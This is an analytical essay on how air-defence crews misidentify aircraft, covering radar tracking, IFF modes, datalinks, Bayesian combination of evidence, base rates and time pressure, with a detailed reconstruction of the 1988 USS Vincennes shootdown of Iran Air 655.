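# Misidentification in air defence: how machine labels, IFF data and operators' expectations produce confident errors when time is short

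## How an air-defence crew comes to label an aircraft

Air-defence crews on ships and in missile batteries watch the sky by radar and shoot down aircraft and missiles that threaten what they protect. In each misidentification described here, a crew mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for an attacker and shot it down. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. American crews using Patriot, a ground-based missile system, shot down two coalition aircraft during the 2003 war in Iraq, killing three airmen. An Iranian battery destroyed Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 near Tehran in 2020, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own strike group.

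A classifier, as the word is used here, is any fixed rule or learned model that assigns a category to an object from measurements. The machines in the older cases did not learn from examples, as today's AI models do. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers, displays and weapons, but the ship had no classifier for aircraft types. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another. People had to do that. Patriot did have a classifier, which sorted objects into categories by fixed rules that engineers had written in advance. Patriot was still highly automated. The psychologist John Hawley, who first worked on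 it in the late 1970s, describes its semi-automatic and automatic operating modes in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017).

### From echo to track

A radar sends out pulses and receives echoes. A single echo is only a detection. According to the American doctrine on air defence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017; a newer edition was issued in April 2023), a computer or an operator must evaluate detections before they become a track. A track is the record a system keeps of one detected object, with its position, course, speed and sometimes height. So even a track without a label contains a judgment that echoes received seconds apart came from the same object.

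The airliner of 1988 shows how a crew fills in the rest of the record. The Vincennes's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles, just after it had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's airlines and military shared. The radar gave the operators its position and speed but not its size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike on it.

The system then gave the track a number so that people and machines could refer to it. A track number helps only while everyone uses it for the same object. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but soon afterwards the number became 4131. About four minutes later an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away.

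### Identity labels and tags

The track then receives an identity label. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) defines the labels pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. A U.S. Army Patriot manual (2016) has a different set, which includes "true friend" and "special friend" but no "neutral". Since systems also differ in how they send and display labels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise planners to consider keeping the number of labels small.

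A person or a machine can set the label. On the Vincennes, an operator marked the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed from land to sea, following an instruction that the published investigation leaves out. The label seems to have been closer to a default for something nobody had identified yet, though it looks like a finding about the aircraft.

American doctrine describes two ways to identify an aircraft without relying on a default label. Positive identification uses evidence from the aircraft itself or about where it came from, such as a sighting, its electronic emissions, a coded radio reply, or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Planners set routes, heights, headings and times for friendly traffic, and crews assume that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to them. If it strays and nothing else identifies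 it, they may assume that it is hostile. The weakness of this method is that friendly aircraft also stray when they are lost, late or damaged. Commanders turn such criteria into a logic tree that classifies each track for as long as it exists.

One shortcut is to copy the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association". Another is an automatic identification function that Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can run with no person involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that this can save work and time when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians or unintended protection for an enemy.

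A tag is free text that an operator types onto a track. On the large screens in front of the Vincennes's captain, a tag could hold 24 characters. Nothing in the description of the display suggests that the computer compared the text with the radar data. About three minutes after the first detection, an operator tagged the airliner "F-14", a fighter that Iran flew.

### The radio question and the reasons for silence

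IFF stands for identification friend or foe. An interrogator on the ship or battery transmits a coded signal at 1030 megahertz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1090 megahertz. The receiving equipment calculates the direction and distance to the transponder, and a computer or an operator matches the reply to a track. The reply's contents depend on the mode of the interrogation.

The older modes are not secure. Mode 1 returns a short mission code, and Mode 2 returns a code for a particular military unit or aircraft. Mode 3, which both airliners and military aircraft use, returns four digits assigned by an air traffic controller. Mode C adds the aircraft's height. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* explains that pilots set the non-secure codes by hand, so they can enter a wrong code by mistake or to deceive. The Iranian airliner sent a Mode 3 reply throughout its flight,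 as it should have. But American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes follow airline routes, so the reply was consistent with an airliner but did not rule out a fighter.

Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted. Only a transponder with the right secret key can answer correctly, so a valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Mode 4 dates from the 1960s, and Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) gives 30 June 2020 as the date by which American forces had to convert to Mode 5. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes two of Mode 5's improvements. Transponders wait a random moment before replying, so answers from aircraft close together do not overlap. Just before firing, a crew can also send a last question that a Mode 5 transponder answers even on standby. In a large test in June 2013, however,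 neither Patriot nor Aegis could make full use of that last question.

No answer is harder to interpret, because quite different situations produce it:

- The aircraft is hostile and has no key. An airliner has none either, since Modes 4 and 5 are for military use only, and so it never answers an encrypted question.
- The aircraft is friendly but its equipment has failed. The British defence ministry linked the loss of a Tornado jet to a Patriot in 2003 to such a failure, as The Register (2004) reported.
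- The crew has loaded the wrong code. Western codes change on a schedule, so yesterday's correct code can be today's silence.
- The interrogator does not work. In the 2013 test an Aegis system could not join at the start because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong.
- The answer arrives, but the crew's display is out of date or the system fails to attach the answer to the shared track. Investigators heard of both on the Gettysburg, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

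In the last two cases, the missing reply is due to something on the ship and gives no information about the aircraft. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that wrong codes or a malfunction do not by themselves justify firing, and that standard Western procedure is for a pilot to go and look at the aircraft when other means fail. A ship or battery usually cannot do this.

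It was not rare for friendly aircraft to give no IFF reply. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System* (2002) called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friends, but also set out what to do when it did not work normally. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq and added that many training exercises had already shown this.

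An IFF reply can also be genuine but come from an aircraft other than the one the operator is checking. Some operators on the Vincennes read replies from a separate box, which did not always link them to a track. The box picked up replies from a range of distances that the operator set by hand, and this range did not move with the aircraft. A military reply from the airfield could therefore appear while the operator was thinking about the airliner.

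### What other units add

A datalink is a network over which ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks and identities. The Vincennes used Link 11. The current American standard is Link 16, which, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) explains, connects ships and fighter jets. With a good link, a crew can see aircraft beyond the range of its own radar and use an identification from someone better placed to make it.

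Data links between units can fail in mundane ways. The Vincennes lost its link for 28 seconds as the airliner approached, and Link 16 had regular outages in the weeks before the Gettysburg fired. In the 2013 test, some units had a valid Mode 5 identity but could not pass it directly over Link 16 because not all units had installed the same version of the message standard. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery "can be very much alone", and thought that people routinely overestimated how much information Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft shared.

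A working link can also mislead crews, because it carries wrong labels as easily as right ones. If one ship calls a track hostile and a second ship repeats the label, the repetition looks like confirmation, but it is only confirmation if the second crew had evidence of its own.

### Permission to fire and the time to decide

Rules of engagement set out when a crew may fire. In American doctrine they never remove a commander's right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the United States revised its rules for captains in the Persian Gulf to stress that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Under such rules a crew uses an aircraft's identity to help judge its intent, and may still conclude that it has to fire when it cannot identify the aircraft.

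The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the authority to assign an identity to a track, to prepare weapons against it, and to engage it. This can put several people between a label and a missile launch, but they may all rely on that same label. The captain of the Vincennes asked his superior, an admiral on another ship, to agree to an engagement. The admiral agreed on condition that the cruiser first warn the aircraft, but his staff had no time to check the identification, so he gave his consent without any new evidence of what the aircraft was.

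The decision window is the time between learning of a possible threat and the last moment at which a decision to fire is useful. For an aircraft flying straight in, it is roughly

(distance when the crew learns of the threat − last useful firing distance) ÷ closing speed.

The Vincennes was reporting an inbound F-14 when the airliner was about 32 nautical miles away, and the ship fired when it was about 10 miles away. At 6 miles a minute, the airliner covered those 22 miles in about 3.7 minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation reached nearly the same figure, 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first awareness of the aircraft to his decision. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the investigation, wrote that the real window was less than a minute, because he counted only from when the aircraft came within ten miles. He also noted that the ship had held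 the track for a little over seven minutes. Which number is fair depends on what else the captain had to do, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. A better radar would not have given him much more time, because the airfield was only 47 miles away.

### Measured, inferred and entered by people

By now the record of one aircraft combines measurements, inferences made by a rule or model, and human-entered context. Human-entered context is everything people add to the picture, including tags, labels, spoken reports, flight schedules, threat warnings and the settings that specify which way a system is pointing. Here is part of what the Vincennes's crew had about four minutes after the first detection.

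| Item | Where it came from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 29 nautical miles, speed about 350 knots | The ship's radar and tracking computer | Measured |
| Height 7,000 feet | The airliner's own Mode C reply | Measured, on the aircraft |
| One continuous track, with a Mode 3 code attached | A computer that matched echoes and replies | Inferred |
| "Unknown-assumed enemy" | An operator who followed a standing instruction | Set by a person |
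| "F-14" on the large screen | An operator who typed a tag | Typed by a person |
| A military Mode 2 reply | An operator who read the separate box and spoke over the internal circuit | Measured, then matched and spoken by a person |

The boundaries between these kinds of entry are slightly blurred. Speed, for instance, is calculated from successive positions. Still, anyone deciding how far to trust an entry needs to know which kind it is, and military displays have not always shown this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a standard for display symbols, uses the same mark for a "hold fire" order whether a machine or an operator imposed it. On the Vincennes, the large screens could show the typed tag beside the track but could not show height as it changed, so an officer had to check a smaller readout for that.

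None of the items in the table could prove that the aircraft was an attacking fighter, and two of them, the tag and the military reply, were wrong about this aircraft. The crew still treated its identity as settled. How do several weak or mistaken inputs lead to a confident identification?

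## What probability theory says about combining uncertain identity evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine pieces of evidence that are each uncertain. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2%, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 49. In this form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

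The starting odds that an aircraft is an attacker come from the base rate, which is how common attackers are among such aircraft before anyone looks at this one. A crew can update those odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the aircraft is an attacker than if it is anything else. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If there are several independent cues, the crew can multiply by each ratio in turn.

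Here is an invented contact, with invented numbers. One in 50 aircraft of this kind is an attacker.

| What the crew learns | Probability if attacker | Probability if not | Ratio | Chance of an attacker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 2% |
| The aircraft sends a military IFF reply | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 34% |
| It does not answer radio calls | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 45% |
| An operator reports that it is descending | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 89% |

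The silence on the radio adds little, because harmless aircraft often fail to answer too. In 1988, Department of Defense investigators thought that an airline pilot climbing out of an airport and busy with two sets of controllers was probably not listening to the distress frequency. They also found that the ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. None of the three cues would convince anyone alone, but together they raise the crew's estimate from 2% to 89%. That confidence is justified if the numbers are right and the cues are independent.

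Some military computers already do this arithmetic. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes the NATO standard method. Each source has a table giving the probability of each possible report for each type of object. The computer multiplies the matching rows, applies a base rate called the "Force Mix Ratio", and alerts the operator if two sources seem to contradict each other.

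### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying works only if each new ratio allows for what the crew already knew. For a second cue that arrives after a first one, the right ratio is

P(second cue | attacker, first cue) ÷ P(second cue | not an attacker, first cue)

Suppose the operator in the example already believes the aircraft is attacking and, glancing at a crowded readout, would therefore report a descent 70% of the time whether or not it was an attacker. The ratio is then 0.7 ÷ 0.7, or 1, so his report leaves the chance of an attacker at 45%. A crew that treats the report as an independent reading would raise its estimate to 89%, and to 99% if it also counts a colleague's repetition of the report. On the Vincennes, three other people backed one operator's report that the airliner was descending, and Admiral Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

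Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model a person who receives some signals that favour A, some that favour B and some that are ambiguous. The person interprets each ambiguous signal according to what he already believes, remembers only that interpretation, and counts it as new evidence. In their example, two signals favour A, three favour B and three are ambiguous, so on balance the evidence favours B. A person who started out leaning towards A remembers five for A and three for B. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, had earlier used a similar model to show that someone can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis this way.

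Fryer and his colleagues also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty and rated which side each summary supported. Their earlier opinions influenced their ratings, which shifted by 0.8 standard deviations from one extreme of opinion to the other. These readers were not in a hurry, the topics were political, and a research summary is much more ambiguous than a height readout. The experiment therefore makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure how strong it is in a radar operator.

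Machines can make the same mistake. If one ship sends an estimate to a second ship, which combines it with its own data and sends the result back, the first ship may count its own measurements twice. Engineers call this "rumor propagation" or "data incest". *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that a network that does not correct for it becomes overconfident and wrong. An exact correction requires a record of where every piece of information came from, which takes a lot of resources in a large network. Military datalinks often do not carry such a record. Bodenmüller points out that Link 16 passes on only the final identity, so the receiving crew cannot see what it was based on. The 2009 edition of the NATO standard *Identification Data Combining Process* has a separate chapter on dependent evidence.

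### Where the starting odds come from

American ships in the Persian Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft between 2 June and 2 July 1988. According to the Department of Defense investigation, 125 of these (83%) went to Iranian military aircraft and two (1.3%) to airliners, proportions that looked like a base rate.

One might conclude that an unknown aircraft over the Gulf was about sixty times as likely to be an Iranian military aircraft as an airliner. But the ships chose whom to challenge. Airliners that flew high and came from countries outside the war were fairly easy to recognise, so crews had little reason to call them. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July. The two sets of odds are related like this:

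odds among challenged aircraft = odds among all aircraft × (share of military aircraft that ships challenged ÷ share of airliners that ships challenged)

The published investigation gives no total for Iranian military flights. Suppose there were 250 in the month, along with 5,000 airliner flights. Airliners would then outnumber Iranian military aircraft in the sky by 20 to 1, although the ships challenged more than 60 Iranian military aircraft for every airliner.

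The 83% is still a reasonable starting point for an aircraft that a crew challenges for the usual reasons, such as its course or where it took off. The crew must not then count those reasons again as evidence against it.

A military aircraft is also not necessarily an attacker. The last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping before the Vincennes fired was on 2 February 1988, so none of the 125 challenged military aircraft went on to make one. Zero attacks from 125 aircraft is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, so the 2% in the invented example is possible. The rate was presumably higher during a gunfight with Iranian boats, since Iranian jets had taken off during a clash at sea that April, but nobody knows by how much.

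Crews probably remember the aircraft they challenged, or heard others challenge, better than the hundreds they ignored. If so, they would learn from a month like this one that aircraft worth worrying about are nearly always military. The most recent weeks would have made F-14s seem especially likely, because the ships challenged none up to 17 June and seven after that. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) modelled people who give too little weight to their prior beliefs, and found that over time their beliefs follow the latest signals. A crew can therefore neglect the true base rate of airliners while relying too heavily on a mistaken expectation.

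### How sure a crew should be before it fires

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to fire, because the two possible errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is an attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrong shot), and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C(missed attack). Firing is the cheaper choice when the second is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

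fire if p > C(wrong shot) ÷ [C(wrong shot) + C(missed attack)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50%. The captain in the invented example should then hold fire at 45%, but the mistaken report of descent leads him to shoot. If a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 90% and he should hold fire even at 89%. If a missed attack is four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold is 20% and he should fire as soon as he sees the military IFF reply, at 34%, even though the aircraft is probably harmless.

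A crew can therefore shoot down an airliner without being sure it is hostile. Crowe wrote that as long as the airliner remained a possible "hostile", the captain of the Vincennes was obliged to treat it like an F-14. Taken literally, this sets the probability of hostility required for firing close to zero, which makes sense only if a missed attack is vastly worse than killing a planeload of passengers. Better identification would then hardly change what crews do, unless it could rule out an attack almost completely.

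The formula simplifies the decision by assuming that the missile would stop the attack, that correct decisions carry no penalty, and that the captain has only two options. He can also wait, warn the aircraft again or turn the ship, and waiting is useful as long as new evidence can still arrive before he must decide. The NATO method assigns a penalty to every combination of identity label and true identity. It uses different penalty tables when the alert state changes from peace to tension, so the same evidence can produce a more hostile label during tension.

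### Telling aircraft apart and deciding how cautious to be

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes attackers from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence a crew requires before it calls something an attacker.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied the same split to aircraft identification. He imagined a battery with four sources: IFF, a visual sighting, a device that recognises aircraft types, and reports over a network. He ranked the 54 possible combinations of their answers by likelihood ratio and showed that every sensible rule calls the aircraft hostile if its combination is above some point in the ranking. The ranking depends only on how good the sources are, and the cut-off only on the base rate and how serious each kind of error is.

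With a cut-off that catches half of the hostile aircraft, his four sources wrongly label about 1% of friends as hostile. Adding three more sources lowers that to about 0.2%, if they are independent of the first four. The added sources increase sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Moving the cut-off without better sources only trades one kind of error for the other. The rules of engagement revised after the attack on the Stark lowered American captains' cut-off but did not help them tell an airliner from a fighter.

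Ralston's numbers are arbitrary, but they show how much the base rate matters. When 90% of aircraft are friends, the rule with the lowest expected loss classifies only 13% of hostile aircraft as hostile. When 99% are friends, it classifies none as hostile. If all four sources point to an enemy, their combined likelihood ratio is 270, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into a probability of 73%. Under the losses he assumed, a hostile classification requires a probability of 90%.

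A much better classifier has the same problem if attacks are rare enough. Suppose it catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of other aircraft, and 10 of 10,000 aircraft are attackers. It will flag about 10 attackers and 100 harmless aircraft, so ten out of eleven alarms will be false. Its error rate on harmless aircraft would have to fall to about 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be correct. At a 1% error rate, it would flag about 18 airliners as attackers in the week of flights through Oman. Patriot crews had a version of this problem in Iraq in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

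A classifier's "99% accurate" rating is therefore a poor guide to how far a crew should trust its alarms. The crew needs to know how often an alarm is right, and that changes with the mix of traffic even if the classifier stays the same.

### What a short deadline does

Psychologists often describe quick choices with evidence-accumulation models, in which a person adds up noisy samples of evidence and chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. If the total is the logarithm of the odds, this is Bayes' rule applied one sample at a time, and the starting point is the prior belief. Time pressure brings the bounds closer together, so the person takes fewer samples and the starting point has more influence.

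Suppose each glance at a harmless aircraft suggests "harmless" two times out of three and "attacker" otherwise. The observer decides when one answer is ahead by a set number of glances. He has had a warning, so he starts with "attacker" one glance ahead.

| Lead needed to decide | Average number of glances, with the head start | Wrong "attacker" decisions, no head start | Wrong "attacker" decisions, with the head start |
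|---|---|---|---|
| Five glances | 16 | 3% | 6% |
| Two glances | 3 | 20% | 47% |

The same small expectation adds 3 percentage points of error when the observer is patient and 27 when he is rushed.

Laboratory results mostly fit this account. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports lower decision bounds in a study with more time pressure, and a starting point biased towards "shoot". *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* found strong biases in fast decisions on visual tasks and much weaker ones in slow decisions. A tighter deadline may increase errors even when people answer no faster. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* compared answers that took the same time and found more errors under the tighter deadline, which a lower bound can explain.

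Researchers disagree about how expectation affects a decision, which matters for air defence. If it only shifts the starting point, a longer look should gradually remove its effect. But Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, concluded that it changes how fast evidence builds up. In that case, every new sample is already tilted towards what the person expects, much as in the model of Fryer and his colleagues, and more time helps less. These experiments tested individuals making simple choices, whereas a crew takes minutes and passes information between many people. I would therefore not apply the numbers to crews, although the direction of the effect seems likely to be the same.

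### Numbers that crews do not have

Ralston thought the hardest step in using his method would be finding out how well each source performs. Performance changes with distance and perhaps with height and viewing angle, and he doubted anyone could measure all the combinations. He suggested asking a panel of experts in the meantime.

The result can depend heavily on the guessed base rate. If one aircraft in 50 is an attacker, the invented contact has a 45% chance of being one after its IFF reply and its silence on the radio. That chance falls to 17% if one aircraft in 200 is an attacker, and rises to 81% if one in 10 is. A crew in the middle of a fight has no good way to choose between these base rates.

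The evidence may also belong to a different aircraft. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a military reply from some other aircraft appears while the operator is checking this one. The likelihood ratio for the reply then falls from 25 to less than 5, and the chance that the aircraft is an attacker, given the reply, falls from 34% to 9%. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, describes a related danger in which evidence attaches correctly to an enemy's track, but that track then passes so close to a civilian's that the system can no longer tell them apart. Farrell argues that the system should give the mixed identity to both tracks until new evidence separates them.

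Farrell also criticises Bayes' rule for dividing all belief among the identities on a list, even if none of them fits. His example is a patient with a headache. One doctor is 99% sure of a migraine and gives a stroke 1%, while another is 99% sure of an allergy and also gives a stroke 1%. Combining the two opinions makes a stroke certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. Farrell prefers a method that puts 99.99% on "something else". *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes another method, which moves conflicting belief to "any of these". A defender of Bayes' rule could reply that the doctors should have put "something else" on the list from the start and given no diagnosis a probability of zero. I find that convincing in theory, but in practice somebody still has to write the list and decide how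 much probability to give "something else".

All these estimates are less stable when an opponent can imitate the cues. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed airline routes, and Iraqi ones had done so on missions against shipping. If 95% of airliners send a civilian reply and only 10% of attackers do, the reply cuts the odds of an attack to about a ninth of their previous value. If half of the attackers learn to send it, the reply cuts the odds only to about half. The correct code from a real airliner is then much weaker evidence that it is not attacking.

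## The Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

The crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes and eight seconds between the first radar contact and the impact of their missiles, and they were fighting gunboats throughout. They had no table of base rates or likelihood ratios. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense investigation, delivered his report 25 days after the shootdown.

Investigators had very good records of part of the incident. Aegis had recorded on tape the aircraft's position, speed and height, the IFF replies that the computer matched to it, and the buttons that operators pressed at many of the consoles. But the tapes did not cover the ship's internal voice circuits or the consoles of the captain and his air-warfare adviser. Accounts of what people said therefore rely mostly on memory. Investigators began collecting them three days after the shootdown, when the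 crew already knew what they had hit.

### What the crew expected

The rules of engagement in force that day were a response to the opposite mistake. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an American radar aircraft told the frigate USS Stark about an Iraqi jet, according to Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. The jet then attacked the ship in error and killed 37 sailors. Afterwards, the United States revised the rules and warned airlines that aircraft which ignored American radio calls in the Gulf could be at risk.

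On 18 April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought a day-long battle in the same waters. Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas. The cruiser USS Wainwright fired at an aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer warnings, and that aircraft was indeed one of the fighters. Afterwards, President Reagan also allowed the navy to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships (Cox, 2018, *The Fog of War*).

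The Vincennes entered the Gulf in late May. In June Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American commanders warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. The warning about the F-14s, however, described them as a threat to allied aircraft. According to intelligence given to the ship on arrival, there was no record of F-14s bombing anything, and one would have to come within two nautical miles of a ship to bomb it. The captain, Will Rogers, also knew that Iranian F-14s might carry other weapons for use against ships.

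At 06:43 GMT on 3 July, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which officers directed the fighting.

### Seven minutes in three versions

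The table compares the tape data with what the crew remembered saying or seeing and what reached the captain. Distances are in nautical miles and times are GMT. The order of events within a minute is sometimes estimated.

| Time | What the tapes recorded | What the crew said or recalled | What the captain was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | First contact at 47 miles, civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy". Two people believe they heard "F-14" | No report to him is listed |
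| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks the flight schedule | No report to him is listed |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only the civilian code | The supervisor announces a military code and a "possible F-14". A colleague types the tag | An F-14 is approaching and does not answer |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells the admiral that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away | It may be a commercial aircraft |
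| 06:52 | 25 to 20 miles, 8,400 to 10,000 feet | Radio warnings give heights of 9,000 and 10,000 feet. One operator recalls saying that the aircraft was descending | His air-warfare officer asks to fire at 20 miles. He waits |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet | One man reports on the aircraft at every pause, first correctly and then as descending | It has veered towards the ships, is descending and is gaining speed |
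| 06:54 | Launch at 10 miles and 12,950 feet, impact at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Several people recall heights between 6,000 and 8,000 feet | He has turned the firing key |

The aircraft climbed continuously. Its speed near the end was about 380 knots, which did not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

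### One military reply

The identification supervisor was responsible for working out what each aircraft was. His separate IFF box showed a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. He announced it to all stations.

Flight 655 almost certainly did not send the Mode 2 code. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode 2 transponder, and the only code Aegis matched to the track was 6760. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the range gate, a range set by hand on the box, stayed on the airfield.

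A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The curve of the earth would normally have blocked the signal at that distance, but that morning a layer of air reaching about 485 feet above the sea was bending radio waves down towards the surface. This effect, called ducting, extended the reach of the ship's radar and IFF. General Crist, the regional commander, found this explanation plausible but noted that nobody could verify where the signal came from.

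After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, interrogated the aircraft again and got only the civilian Mode 3 reply. If the aircraft had sent the first military code, it should probably have been able to send it again, so the missing code was some evidence against an F-14. Crist wrote that the coordinator and the air-warfare officer were still convinced it was one.

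Some of the crew may also have been thinking of a fighter before the code appeared. Two people believed they had heard a report of an F-14 in the first minute, and the coordinator recalled hearing "possible F-4". If they remembered the order correctly, colleagues were already talking about fighters when the supervisor read the code.

### The late flight and the lone objection

When the track first appeared, the supervisor checked the commercial schedule for a harmless explanation. The schedule listed flight 655's departure as 09:50 Iranian time, but the aircraft had left 27 minutes late, at 10:17. Dotterway writes that the supervisor therefore decided the track was not flight 655. The next airliner was not due to leave until 12:40.

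The timetable check was much weaker than it looked. A fighter has no reason to match an airline timetable, but an airliner running half an hour late, which is not unusual, would not match it either. The mismatch should have only slightly raised the odds that the aircraft was a fighter.

Even the time of day was easy to get wrong. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* puts the take-off at 09:47, half an hour earlier than Dotterway does, because it uses a different local time. By the case study's clock, the flight left three minutes early. American commanders had first sent airline schedules to the ships only five days before.

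At 06:51 an officer watching the aircraft climb slowly through about 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and told the captain and the air-warfare officer it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The published timeline lists no further discussion of this, and according to Admiral Crowe nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 identification.

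The airliner's route also made it look suspicious. It was a little over three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway, well inside the limits. The air-warfare officer's screen showed the airway as a single line. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre and thought this one was behaving unusually.

### What the screens showed

The captain and his senior officers shared four large screens, each 42 inches square. An operator could put "F-14" beside the track for all of them to see, but the label did not show that the identification rested on one reply that Aegis had never matched to that track. Crist wrote that once someone had entered the label in the system, it formed a "positive, authoritative identification".

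The smaller readout listed the aircraft's height among its track number, course, speed, distance, IFF codes and other details. It showed the current height but not the trend, so anyone checking whether the aircraft was climbing had to remember an earlier figure and compare. The captain did not normally use his readout, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. His display was set to follow the gunboats.

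He relied on the air-warfare officer beside him, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking them against the readout directly in front of him. The officer later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. He was also busy as the ship's main radio link to the admiral's staff for both the air and the surface battle.

For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer from the coordinator's seat to one beside his own, as an adviser. On 3 July the coordinator was a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for the job and worked largely as a console operator. Crist concluded that this denied Rogers a second check on the operators' reports. The tactical information coordinator thought the new officer was a weak leader and began to take the lead himself.

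### How a climb became a descent

Some of the crew were reading the aircraft's altitude correctly. The ship's radio warnings, which other ships heard, gave it as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and then 9,000 and 10,000 feet at 06:52. These figures agree with the tapes. Anyone who had compared the warnings would have known the aircraft was climbing.

The report that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator. He recalled that it was at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, which was correct. He then began speaking in every gap on the internal circuit because he feared that the officers would forget the aircraft while dealing with the gunboats. He testified that he reported decreasing altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9 as the missiles were launched. He was reportedly yelling by the end.

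Fogarty suggested two simple mistakes that could explain the reported descent. The coordinator might have called out only distances, which listeners took for heights, or he might have misread his display and swapped the two numbers. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which fits both explanations. If "eleven, ten, nine" were miles but were taken as thousands of feet, the aircraft would seem to lose 1,000 feet with each mile. This does not prove that distance and height were confused, but such a mistake is a simpler explanation than the coordinator imagining a whole dive.

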